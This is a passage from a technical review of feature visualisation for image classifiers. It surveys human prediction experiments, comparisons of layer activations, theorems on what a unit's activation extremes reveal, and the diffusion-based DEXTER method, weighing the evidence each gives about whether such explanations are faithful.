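All the accuracies so far come from photographs near the ends of a unit's activation range. Borowski and colleagues chose these to estimate the best performance people could reach, and warned that the result might not carry over to less extreme images. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that this warning was justified when they repeated the experiment for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained with CLIP, drawing the strongly activating option from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top.

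A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. Yet this small change sharply reduced accuracy when the references were photographs, and brought it close to chance when they were synthetic images. The units people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder versions.

One could object that the harder task is unfair because a unit might respond very strongly to one kind of thing and moderately to another, and reference images chosen from the strongest responses would show only the first kind. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes a second kind less likely but does not rule it out, because two kinds of image can easily share one smooth distribution. In either case, someone who has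 studied the images that activate a unit most strongly can recognise other images that do so, but can say little about most of the photographs the unit responds to.

### A better synthetic image

These results might reflect a weakness of Olah's method rather than of synthetic images in general. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) proposed a replacement, MACO, in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. Any image can be written as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). Because people recognise objects mainly by phase, MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over ImageNet photographs and changes only the phases to raise the unit's activation. The prior is still weak, since it consists of one set of average magnitudes.

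Fel and colleagues adapted the occlusion test for their user study, recruiting 191 people and analysing the answers of 174. Each person saw images from Olah's method, MACO images with or without a mask that hides unimportant regions, or no images. The odds of a correct answer were about twice as high with masked MACO images as with no images, and two and a half times as high with unmasked ones. Doubling the odds would take someone from 60% correct to 75%. People also did better with MACO than with Olah's method, which did not differ significantly from showing no images.

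Prediction did improve, but the result is hard to compare with the earlier ones because the units came from the output layer, where each stands for a class such as "peacock", "broccoli" or "cowboy boot". A participant who recognises broccoli in the synthetic image can choose the copy in which the broccoli is visible, and the word "broccoli" would often have helped just as much. The study didn't test photographs, the baseline that beat the older method, so it can't show whether MACO does as well as they do.

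The choice of occlusions also mattered a lot. In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the less harmful square where the activation stayed highest, as in the 2021 study. That square often landed on the background, and people who saw no synthetic images were right 83% of the time. For the main study, they moved it onto another object or another part of the same object. They also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance. Those people may have misunderstood the question, but the same rule would remove anyone the images consistently misled.

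### Whether an image matches a word

Measuring prediction takes a lot of work, and many studies use a simpler test of whether people can recognise what an image shows. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested both in *VITAL*, and the two tests support different conclusions. Their method takes real photographs of a class, or pieces of photographs that strongly activate an inner unit, and records the distribution of their activations in several layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations have a similar distribution, rather than maximising an activation. For inner units, it also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the unit.

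The larger study had 58 participants and three parts. In the first, participants rated how well an image matched a class name. In the second, they rated how well an image for an inner unit matched photographs that strongly activate that unit. In the third, they described an image in their own words, and a language model measured how close the description was to the class name. VITAL did much better than the other methods in all three parts.

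None of these questions asks people to predict what the classifier will do. The first and third measure whether an image is recognisable as its class, which is a form of plausibility. The second comes closer, because the photographs reflect the unit's behaviour. But VITAL builds its images to share the statistics of such photographs, so the method partly guarantees a good match. The photographs can also contain things the unit ignores, and an image that reproduces them would get a higher rating. Weighting by contribution should reduce this problem, but the ratings can't show whether it does.

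A separate study with 42 participants used the occlusion test on ResNet-50, and so did measure prediction:

| Method | Correct, class units | Correct, inner units |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | not applicable |
| MACO | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| Olah's method | 90.5% | 87.3% |

VITAL scores highest among the methods that work for both kinds of unit, but the margins are small. The percentages are consistent with 42 answers per method for class units and 126 for inner units. If those counts are right, VITAL beat MACO by three answers on class units and eight on inner units. The study also covered only four class units and nine inner ones. More importantly, Görgün and colleagues report no result for people who saw no images. Such people scored 83% in the pilot, so a score of 90% or more is hard to interpret without that comparison.

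### What a correct prediction shows about faithfulness

The imaginary waterbird classifier uses only the water, but its synthetic image also shows a beak. The two-photograph test cannot detect this error, because a participant who has seen the image will still correctly choose a duck on a lake over an empty desert. The occlusion test would reveal it. If one copy of a photograph has the beak covered and the other has the water covered, the synthetic image gives the participant no reason to choose either, so they have to guess.

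A correct prediction shows that the image contains some information about the unit, and that people can use it for inputs like those in the test. It does not show that everything in the image matters to the unit, and it does not require much understanding. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised by participants' correct choices and could not tell how the participants had made them.

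Poor predictions don't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. An image might show exactly the texture that activates a unit, and people might still fail to spot that texture in a photograph. These experiments test the image and the viewer together, so they are better at showing that an explanation isn't very useful than at showing why.

People could predict an inner unit's activation perfectly even if the classifier did not use that unit. Colin and colleagues reduce this problem by testing features that contribute strongly to a classifier's predictions. A separate network extracted each feature, which is a direction in the activations rather than a single unit. Participants saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heatmaps of where the feature was active, then clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. The task had no second option, so they could not answer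 by elimination. A click at an average spot scored 50 and a perfect click scored 100. The median score ranged from 71 to 86 across the six models. Participants saw all three kinds of evidence together, so the result does not show how much the synthetic image contributed.

Other participants described the features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, a model trained without labels, although confidence differed little between models. People also located DINOv2's features least accurately and agreed least when describing them.

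## Whether synthetic images are processed like natural ones

People who study a unit's synthetic images can predict something about the unit, but mostly near the ends of its activation range. One possible reason is that a synthetic image activates the unit in a different way than a photograph does. A unit for cats might respond to photographs because earlier units detect fur and paws, but respond to a synthetic image because of some odd texture. The synthetic image would then show what activates the unit most but be a poor guide to how the unit responds to photographs.

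Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) investigated this possibility in *Don't trust your eyes*. They first showed that someone with access to a network can change its feature visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on natural images. This proves only that such a mismatch is possible. The rest of the paper presents an experiment and a set of theorems about networks that nobody has tampered with.

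### The path through the layers

The experiment uses Inception V1 and images made by Olah's method for units in the last layer. Each of these units stands for a class, so it is clear which photographs should activate it. Different photographs of cats should activate some of the same earlier units, because cats share features such as paws. A good synthetic image of a cat should activate many of those units.

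For each layer, Geirhos and colleagues measure how similar two images are by the Spearman rank correlation between their activations. They average this over three kinds of pair: two photographs of the same class (S_same), two photographs of different classes (S_diff), and a photograph and a synthetic image of the same class (S_syn). They then rescale the result:

similarity = (S_syn − S_diff) / (S_same − S_diff)

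The similarity is 1 when synthetic images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble one another, and 0 when they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of some other class do. In a made-up example where S_same is 0.30, S_diff is 0.20 and S_syn is 0.21, the similarity is 0.1.

The similarity stays near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a photograph of a cat has about as much in common with a synthetic cat as with a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rises in the last third. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same pattern.

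The mismatch matters because it lasts well into the middle of the network, where Geirhos and colleagues expect a useful picture to share higher-level features with the photographs. A mismatch in only the earliest layers would not matter much, since a good drawing of a cat also differs from a photograph in its edges and colours. The later rise in similarity is only weak evidence that the network processes synthetic images like natural ones. The optimisation pushes up the class score, which the network computes from its last layers, so one would expect some resemblance there even if earlier layers processed the images differently.

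The experiment is fairly small. Comparing every pair of photographs in every layer would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so Geirhos and colleagues sampled pairs from ten random classes, with ten synthetic images for each. They tested only one network and one visualisation method, and acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

Ordinary unfamiliarity is not enough to explain why synthetic images take an unusual path. Geirhos and colleagues recomputed S_same and S_diff with two sets of less familiar photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the usual classes, but standard models are about 10–15% less accurate on it. NINCO contains only things that belong to no ImageNet class. Even in NINCO, photographs of the same class resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. However, synthetic images may well be much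 further from ordinary photographs than anything in NINCO is.

Borowski and colleagues found that synthetic images nearly always activate a unit about ten times as strongly as photographs do. Stopping the optimisation early, when the activation reaches the level of a photograph, does not make the images look more natural. The resulting images have little contrast and show hardly anything meaningful.

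### How much the check can show

The comparison is strict because each layer's vector has a separate entry for every position in the image (the largest vector has 802,816 entries). An eye in one corner and an eye in the middle therefore count as different activations. Photographs of one class often share a layout, whereas Olah's method tends to repeat a pattern across the whole frame. This difference in layout could explain some of the low similarity. Averaging each feature map over all positions before comparing would show how much.

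Supporters of synthetic images could also object that these images are meant to leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause. A picture of nothing but a cat's face would lack the sofa and the carpet, so it would differ from photographs wherever the network registers sofas and carpets. *Feature Accentuation* similarly argues that a visualisation may have to depart from natural images to reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature. Some departure from the natural path might therefore be desirable. This could reasonably explain a similarity below 1, but not one near 0, because a cat's face should still make the image more like a photograph of a cat than like one of a pizza.

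A pass would also be hard to interpret because this check, like the weight randomisation test, can expose a bad method but cannot show that a method is good. Geirhos and colleagues imagine a unit that responds to grass, in a network whose training photographs show every cow on grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check without revealing that the unit ignores the cow. The beak in the picture for the imaginary waterbird classifier would pass in the same way.

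The check is limited because it measures how similar activations are, not what the output depends on. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) applies a layer-by-layer comparison to methods that mark the important parts of an input, so it adds a separate intervention to test this dependence.

### Images that stay closer to the path

Geirhos and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a new visualisation method run the check on it. *Feature Accentuation* did so. Its method starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise and looks for

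x* = argmax [ f(x) − λ‖a(x) − a(x₀)‖ ]

where f(x) is the activation of the chosen unit and a(x) is the vector of activations in some other layer, usually an early one. The penalty keeps the new image close to the photograph as the network represents it. (The method also applies the same random crops and noise to both images at each step.)

Ordinary feature visualisations again scored low. The accentuated images matched photographs of their class even more closely than the photographs matched one another. With λ at zero, the images became more like ordinary visualisations. With a very large λ, they matched the photographs well in the early layers but less well in the later ones, so the best value lay in between.

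Maximising an activation therefore doesn't have to take an image off the natural path. But the penalty optimises for something close to what the check measures, and a method that returned the original photograph unchanged would also pass. *Feature Accentuation* includes an example that could mislead readers, in which increasing the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph adds parts of a school bus, although the network had detected nothing like a school bus in the iguana. The paper proposes showing the changes only where a separate method indicates that the original photograph already activated the unit. The images did help people a little, with 58.4% of predictions correct, compared with 55.9% for strongly activating photographs.

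Görgün and colleagues give another kind of evidence that images from older methods differ from natural ones. ResNet-50 assigned only 21.3% of the images from Olah's method, and 29.4% of those from MACO, to the class they were meant to show. It did so for 99.9% of the images from the group's own method, VITAL, which matches the distribution of activations in real photographs. Evidently, an image can greatly raise the score for its intended class while raising another class's score even more.

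Görgün and colleagues also compared activations in the second-to-last layer for five breeds of dog. In a two-dimensional projection, VITAL's images fell among the photographs of the right breed, while images from a method like Olah's collapsed onto a single point away from all the photographs. This is encouraging for VITAL, but the layer is near the output, where even Olah's images did better in the check on Inception V1. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) measures how far visualisations deviate from photographs of the same class in intermediate layers, and finds that MACO does better than Olah's method.

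Networks may process even realistic images from a separate generative model differently from natural ones. *CoSy* (2024) compared generated and natural images of 50 classes and found that the activations of the corresponding output units overlapped strongly. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (Sen Sarma, Hitzler and Vasserman, 2026) examined the hidden layers of scene-recognition networks, using variants of Stable Diffusion to generate images with content similar to that of real photographs. The generated images produced different activations from the photographs, and simple image degradation did not fully account for the difference. A normal class score is therefore weak evidence that a network processed a generated image like a natural one, even when the image looks realistic.

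### What the extremes of a function reveal

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues concern what a reader could conclude about the rest of a unit's behaviour if a visualisation method always found the unit's true maximum and minimum.

They treat a unit as a function f that takes an image, written as d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. The visualisation is

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

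that is, the inputs where f is lowest and highest, and its values there. A decoder D is any rule for turning this information into a guess about the whole function. Its error, ‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞, is the largest gap between the guess and the true value over all possible inputs.

Proposition 1 gives a decoder that works equally well for every function:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

This decoder always outputs the midpoint between the lowest and highest values, without using the images. Its error is therefore never more than half the range.

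Theorem 1 is that no decoder has a better guarantee. For every D and every f in a given class of functions, there is a function f′ in the same class with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min) / 2

The theorem covers several classes, including all functions that a neural network can compute.

Theorem 2 concerns an easier task, which is to say only whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Let m be the midpoint. For every D and every f that is not constant, there is again an f′ in the same class with Φ(f′) = Φ(f), and an input x for which

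1[f′(x) > m] ≠ 1[D(Φ(f′))(x) > m]

So the decoder puts at least one input on the wrong side of the midpoint.

Two functions of a single number show why. Take f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x), which are a simple case of the pair in the proof:

| x | f₁(x) | f₂(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, one is at its minimum and the other at its maximum, so any single guess of the value there is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The problem doesn't depend on f₁ being 0 at many other points or f₂ being 1 at many. The functions x¹⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰ each have just one minimum and one maximum, in the same places, and at x = 0.5 they are about 0.001 and 0.999.

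The natural response is to assume more about the unit. Geirhos and colleagues consider ten classes of function, and ask what a reader who knows the class can reliably predict:

| What the reader knows about f | The value f(x), exactly or within a chosen error | Whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a black box) | No | No |
| A neural network | No | No |
| A neural network trained to minimise its average error | No | No |
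| Lipschitz: f changes no faster than a known rate L | No | Only for small L |
| Piecewise affine: made of straight or flat pieces | No | No |
| Monotone: f never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| Convex: f never goes above a straight line between two of its points | No | No |
| Affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), several inputs | No | No |
| Affine, one input | Yes | Yes |
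| Constant | Yes | Yes |

The functions f₁ and f₂ account for several rows. Both are monotone and piecewise affine, and a ReLU network can compute them exactly. For the row about training, the proof uses a distribution of training data for which f₁ or f₂ is the best possible answer. "Trained" in that row therefore means trained on some data, which need not resemble ImageNet.

Convexity helps a little. It rules out f₂ and reduces the unavoidable error from half the range to a quarter. A limit on the rate of change helps only if it is tight. At L = 2, both f₁ and f₂ are still possible, but at L = 1 the only way to get from 0 to 1 is the straight line f(x) = x.

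The most surprising row is the one for affine functions with several inputs, which are about as simple as a unit could be. Let x₁ again stand for a beak and x₂ for water, and compare 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ with 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂. Both units are most active when beak and water are present and least active when both are absent. For a beak on dry land, one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. (The appendix of *Don't trust your eyes* wrongly counts functions whose minimum is at (0, 0) among those a reader can always recover. The row in the table is correct all the same.)

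A prior can supply the missing information. If we subtract (x₁² + x₂²)/2 from each unit's activation before maximising, the best inputs become (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are the units' weights. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make affine functions predictable. But this depends on knowing that the unit is affine, and units deep inside an image classifier aren't.

### From guarantees to trained networks

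The theorems concern the worst case. Every reader would be misled by some function, but that function need not be a unit in Inception V1. The theorems therefore don't conflict with the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance, because people can guess well about the units that training produces even if they would guess badly about functions it never produces.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, so a network could easily learn something similar in training. That seems right, but we don't know how often it happens. They acknowledge that finding out would require a much better theory of what networks learn from realistic data, and they leave this as an open problem.

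The standard of prediction is also strict, because one wrong prediction counts as failure. Most possible inputs are noise, and a reader who correctly predicted the activation for every photograph ever taken would still fail by getting one pattern of static wrong. People also draw on knowledge that the decoder lacks when they assume, for instance, that a unit activated by one dog's eye will respond to another's. That assumption is often sensible, but the synthetic image doesn't justify it.

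Images optimised for extreme activation are sometimes informative. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a model that predicts brain activity. For the fusiform face area, which is known to respond to faces, repeated runs produced face-like images. However, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, and the paper warns that such images exceed anything in the natural distribution and may reflect peculiarities of the model.

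The theory also suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception V1. They started from photographs that strongly activate a unit, increased the activation step by step, and measured how sharply the direction of steepest increase turned. People tended to find units easier to interpret when this direction turned less in the first few steps (the rank correlation between turning and interpretability was −0.36). A second measure of linearity, the distance from a straight path, had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which is fair because two reasonable measures gave such different results.

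Another way past the theorems is to show more than the extremes. Zhou and colleagues replace the single best image with a distribution over images,

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

where p(x) is the probability of a natural image, s(x) is the activation, β sets how strongly to favour high activations, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. As β grows, the distribution shrinks towards the most strongly activating images. At moderate values it also includes images that activate the unit less strongly but are more typical.

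Rearranging the formula gives s(x) = [log(q(x)/p(x)) + log Z] / β. Someone who knew both distributions exactly could therefore recover the activation for every natural image, up to a constant, which is impossible from the extremes alone. But no reader sees a whole distribution. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, four raters saw four images for each of 100 features of DINOv3, an image model. They gave these sets an average of 2.92 out of 4 for how clearly they conveyed a shared meaning, compared with 1.92 for MACO. These ratings measure plausibility. Zhou and colleagues concede that a prior for natural images may miss unnatural evidence that the model uses.

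The usual advice is to look at synthetic images together with photographs that strongly activate the unit. These photographs pass the path check because they are natural images, but they provide no guarantee in the theorems' sense, since two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points but behave very differently nearby. Geirhos and colleagues also cite work showing that someone can manipulate a network's top-activating photographs.

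Testing on randomly chosen photographs allows a kind of guarantee, because ordinary behaviour no longer has to be inferred from extremes. Suppose a synthetic image suggests that a unit responds to dogs' eyes. A researcher can predict the unit's activation for each of 1,000 random photographs, then compare the predictions with the actual activations. If 900 predictions are right, the rule is very probably right for around 90% of photographs from the same source, whatever kind of function the unit computes. Because dogs' eyes are rare, the researcher would want to check photographs with and without them separately. An occlusion test could then check whether the eyes themselves matter.

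Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation for exploration, not confirmation, which seems right to me. The synthetic image can suggest the hypothesis about dogs' eyes even if it activates the unit through a path that natural images don't use, because the test on photographs doesn't depend on where the hypothesis came from. The advice matters most for an outside auditor, who can't rule out that the developer manipulated the visualisations.

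## Images and written reports made with a diffusion model: DEXTER

Readers have to work out for themselves what the images made by Olah's method or MACO show. DEXTER, a method from October 2025, uses a large pretrained image generator to produce realistic pictures that a classifier puts in a chosen class, and a large pretrained language model to write a report on what the pictures have in common. The result is much easier to read than a MACO image, but more of its content can come from somewhere other than the classifier.

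### Optimising a prompt instead of pixels

The main idea comes from an earlier method, DiffExplainer. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, left the pixels alone and adjusted the text input t of a diffusion model G, looking for

t* = argmax a(G(t))

where a is the activation of the chosen unit. The formula has no penalty R for unnatural images, because G turns almost any prompt into something like a photograph. The prompt is "soft", which means that it consists of numbers that take the place of a word but need not correspond to any real word. Each optimisation step starts from new random noise, so that the prompt works for many images and not just one.

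For the "bee" class of CaffeNet, an older ImageNet classifier, the pictures showed flowers and no bees. For "dog sled" they showed dogs, snow and trees, but no sled. An earlier method, whose generator had learned to produce ImageNet-like pictures, kept producing bees, and Pennisi and colleagues argue that this hid the classifier's reliance on flowers. Their argument is supported by the fact that the diffusion model can draw bees, so its prior doesn't explain why they are missing. But Pennisi and colleagues acknowledge that the search sometimes gets stuck, depending on the random start. It may therefore have missed a picture of a bee on a flower that would have scored higher than the flowers alone.

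Pennisi and colleagues also compared DiffExplainer with Salient ImageNet, a dataset in which people have labelled the five most important units for each class as core (responding to the object) or spurious (responding to something that accompanies it). For animate classes whose five units all had the same label, DiffExplainer agreed with the human labels more than 80% of the time. For classes with a mixture of labels, agreement fell to about 50%, roughly chance level. They attribute the drop to the human labels, which is possible, but mixed classes are also the ones where a method has to distinguish core units from spurious ones.

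### How DEXTER works

Nobody can read a soft prompt. Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025), in *DEXTER*, therefore made the search end in real words:

1. The starting point is a sentence with blanks, such as "a picture of a ... with ... and ...". In front of it stands a soft prompt, a single vector of 768 numbers. This vector is the only thing that changes during the search.
2. BERT, with its weights fixed, gives every word in its vocabulary a score for each blank. The soft prompt steers these scores away from the completions BERT would normally prefer.
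3. A function called the Gumbel-softmax picks one word for each blank. Choosing a word is a jump, which has no useful gradient, so the function treats the jump as a smooth change in probabilities when it computes the gradient.
4. A table converts each word from BERT's vocabulary to the one CLIP uses. Words without a counterpart produce a meaningless input, so the search learns to avoid them.
5. CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into a vector, and Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, makes a picture from it.
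6. The target classifier scores the picture, and the gradient of that score passes back through all these models to the soft prompt.

By the time the gradient reaches the soft prompt, it is very weak. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore added a second training signal. For each blank i, the method remembers the word yᵢ that has given the best results so far, averaged over every time BERT chose it, and rewards BERT for choosing it again. For a single class, the quantity to minimise is

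L = −log n − Σ log sᵢ(yᵢ)

where n is the classifier's probability for the class and sᵢ(yᵢ) is BERT's probability for the remembered word, or pseudo-label. The classifier influences the second term only through which words the method remembers.

To write a report on a class, DEXTER collects 50 generated images that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini, a model that accepts images and text, describes each image in a sentence. DEXTER then gives a second copy of the model the descriptions, the class name and an explanation of how the images were made. It instructs this copy to identify the attributes the classifier uses and to end by judging whether the class is biased.

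Carnemolla and colleagues call the method data-free because it needs none of the classifier's training images. But it uses BERT, CLIP, Stable Diffusion and GPT-4o mini, which were all trained on very large amounts of data and introduce their own associations.

The first test used a robust ResNet-50 and 30 classes from Salient ImageNet, 15 with only spurious units in their top five and 15 with only core units. For each class, Carnemolla and colleagues generated 100 images from the final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class:

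| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 43.1% | 86.4% |
| Description by ChatGPT | 41.2% | 78.5% |
| Captions from DiffExplainer | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| DEXTER | 63.0% | 87.9% |

For core classes, DEXTER barely outperformed a prompt with only the class name. Its advantage was in the spurious classes, where a picture of the object often isn't enough for the classifier to predict the class. Without the pseudo-labels, the average over all 30 classes fell from 75.4% to 11.8%. These figures show that the search works, but they are little evidence of which parts of the pictures mattered, because the search optimizes for high scores.

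### Recovering known biases

Tests on classifiers with known biases are more informative. For Waterbirds, Carnemolla and colleagues ran a one-word search four times for each class, excluding words already found. The search returned "fence", "woods", "jungle" and "backyard" for landbirds, and "seas", "sea", "lake" and "harbor" for waterbirds, none of which names a bird. CelebA is a collection of portraits in which few of the people with blond hair are men. For a classifier trained on it to recognise blond hair, the words were "woman", "person", "head" and "girl".

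Carnemolla and colleagues next used CLIP to compare every training photograph with the words for each class. They put mismatches, such as a landbird that was closer to the waterbird words, into a separate group of exceptions. They then trained a new classifier with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest error. Compared with ordinary training, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 62.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 91.3% on CelebA. The same training with the true group labels gave 89.9% and 90.0%. So the words divide the photographs well enough to correct the bias, although this step does need the dataset.

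It is less clear what the classifier responded to in the generated pictures. Stable Diffusion may draw blond hair on girls more often than on men. If so, "a picture of a girl" would raise the score of a classifier that used only hair, and the word "girl" would reflect an association in Stable Diffusion. Running the classifier on generated pictures of dark-haired girls and blond men would show whether it also uses gender. The Waterbirds result is less doubtful because Kirichenko and colleagues had already shown, by changing the backgrounds, that classifiers trained on this dataset rely on them.

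Carnemolla and colleagues tested the written reports separately on FairFaces, a dataset of faces. They trained two classifiers to distinguish people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59, one on balanced data and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER wrote a report on each class of each classifier, and all four reports were correct in labelling the skewed classifier biased and the balanced one unbiased. Guessing would get all four right one time in 16, so the result is promising but should be repeated with more classifiers.

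The details of the reports are less reliable than the verdicts. For the younger class of the skewed classifier, the report listed the over-representation of men third, as something that "could suggest" a bias, after skin tone and idealised facial features, neither of which had a planted bias. The report on the older class mentioned the predominance of women, along with lighter skin and "youthful characteristics", which are unexpected in pictures of people in their fifties. A plausible explanation is that the classifier uses gender as a shortcut and so puts some young women in the older class, which would make the youthful faces a real symptom of the planted bias. But the report attributed them to social standards that equate youth with attractiveness. One-sentence descriptions of faces can't support that claim, so it looks like a confabulation, though the observation itself may well have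 been correct.

Carnemolla and colleagues also compared the four reports with ones that the same language model wrote from captions of the real training images. The average similarity was 0.90, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. This score is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two reports on different classifiers would be, since all the reports follow one template and discuss faces and bias.

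### What the 100 participants judged

The user study had two parts and involved 100 crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first part, each participant saw 15 generated images, some from DEXTER and some from DiffExplainer. Each image appeared next to a photograph with a heatmap that marked in red where a unit of the robust ResNet-50 was active. Participants chose how the red area and the generated image were similar, such as in shape, colour, texture, meaning or context, or answered that they were not.

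Participants more often found similarities in meaning or context for DEXTER's images, and in shape, colour or texture for DiffExplainer's. They answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference between the methods was statistically significant, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.032).

This part of the study measured whether an image resembles a highlighted region, which isn't direct evidence of faithfulness. The highlighting comes from GradCAM heatmaps, which could be wrong. Even an accurate heatmap shows where a unit is active but not what it responds to there. If the red area covers a duck's head and the water around it, a picture of a duck's head will resemble that area whether the unit detects beaks, feathers or ripples. Participants also didn't have to predict anything about the classifier, unlike those in Borowski and colleagues' experiments.

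In the second part, participants gave the four FairFaces reports an average rating of 4.01 on a scale of 1 to 5. They were told whether the training data contained a gender bias and rated whether the report correctly identified its presence or absence. This checks the report against a known fact about the data, which is better than asking whether it sounds convincing. But a report that listed the planted bias and four others could earn a high rating even if the classifier had none of the other four. A different test is whether people can find a flaw they haven't been told about, including a trigger that experimenters have planted.

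### Telling the sources of content apart

Content that the classifier doesn't use can enter DEXTER's output at three points. BERT has to fill each blank with a single word from its vocabulary, so it can leave out features that no single word describes and add words only because they go well together. Stable Diffusion then draws much more than the prompt mentions, such as boats and gulls in a harbour. GPT-4o mini selects what goes in the captions and interprets them. Its instructions tell it to describe ethnicity and age whenever the subject is a person, so these topics will appear in a report on faces whether or not they affect the score. As a check, DEXTER keeps only images that the classifier assigns to the target class, which shows that the whole image was sufficient for that classification but not which parts were needed.

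Carnemolla and colleagues ran three experiments to rule out such contamination. In the first, they generated images three times from the same prompts for eight classes, and the scores varied by less than three percentage points. This rules out luck but not a consistent bias in Stable Diffusion, which would be the same every time.

The second experiment started the search from a misleading pseudo-label, such as "lion" for the tiger class. The final prompts worked as well as those from a normal start (76.8% against 75.4%), so the search can recover from a bad first word. But both conditions used the same BERT and Stable Diffusion models, so any association these models had learned would have affected both conditions equally.

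The third experiment tested the report writer. A language model extracted visual cues from the report on each of the 30 classes, and Carnemolla and colleagues added them to the prompt "a picture of a [class name]". The share of images that the classifier recognised rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. It went up for 20 classes, down for three and stayed at 100% for seven. The only large fall was for "rifle", from 85% to 68%, when the cues added people in dark clothing, jackets and sunglasses. Carnemolla and colleagues consider this the only clear case of hallucination.

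Some of the cues, however, seem likely to help Stable Diffusion more than they reveal about the classifier. The classifier recognised none of the images made from the prompt "A picture of a puck", but it recognised 79% after ice hockey gameplay was added to the prompt. The classifier may rely on hockey players, or Stable Diffusion may not draw a recognisable puck until the prompt mentions hockey. The largest gain, 81 points, was for "miniskirt", where the cue was "women wearing miniskirts", which repeats the name of the class. Adding a cue to the prompt changes the whole picture, so a cleaner intervention would remove only the hockey players from a finished picture and measure the score again.

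The best way to separate the sources is to change only the classifier. The FairFaces experiment did this, and the same BERT, Stable Diffusion and GPT-4o mini produced different verdicts for the skewed and the balanced classifier. In a similar comparison of four ImageNet classifiers, DEXTER labelled the "jeep" class biased in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the robust version, a difference that must come from the classifiers or from chance in the search. It labelled "baseball player" biased in all four. Carnemolla and colleagues take this as a sign of bias in ImageNet, on which all four were trained. But all four verdicts also came from the same generator and report writer, and a bias in either would produce the same pattern.

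### The least change that reaches a given activation

The opposite experiment is to keep the classifier and change the prior. To interpret the result, we need to know what the prior should contribute in the first place, and Zhou and colleagues offer a formal answer. They look for the distribution q that stays as close as possible to p, the distribution of natural images, while the average activation s is at least m. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence,

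KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x) / p(x))

which is zero when q and p are the same and grows as q favours images that are rare under p. The solution is the distribution from the previous section,

q_β(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z

with β just large enough for the average activation to reach m. The proof is short. For any q, substituting the formula for q_β gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q_β) + β · (average of s under q) − log Z

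The average is at least m and a divergence is never negative, so KL(q‖p) is at least βm − log Z. Only q_β achieves this minimum. If natural images already have an average activation of m or more, β is zero and q_β is the same as p.

A made-up example shows how β trades readability against activation. Suppose there are only four kinds of image. A photograph gets a waterbird score of 2 if it contains water and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not it shows a bird. An unreadable pattern of static, which almost never occurs in nature, scores 5.

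| | Score | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No water | 0 | 89.99% | 54% | 11% | 0.2% |
| Bird on water | 2 | 9% | 40% | 57% | 10% |
| Water, no bird | 2 | 1% | 4.5% | 6.4% | 1.1% |
| Static | 5 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 26% | 89% |
| Average score | | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.56 | 4.66 |
| KL(q‖p) | | 0 | 0.44 | 2.98 | 8.07 |

At β = 1, nearly all the images are readable, but more than half of them don't activate the unit at all. At β = 3, the average score is close to its maximum, but a reader would see mostly static. If the activations of natural images follow a standard normal distribution, the average activation under q_β is β and the divergence from natural images is β²/2, so doubling the average activation quadruples the divergence.

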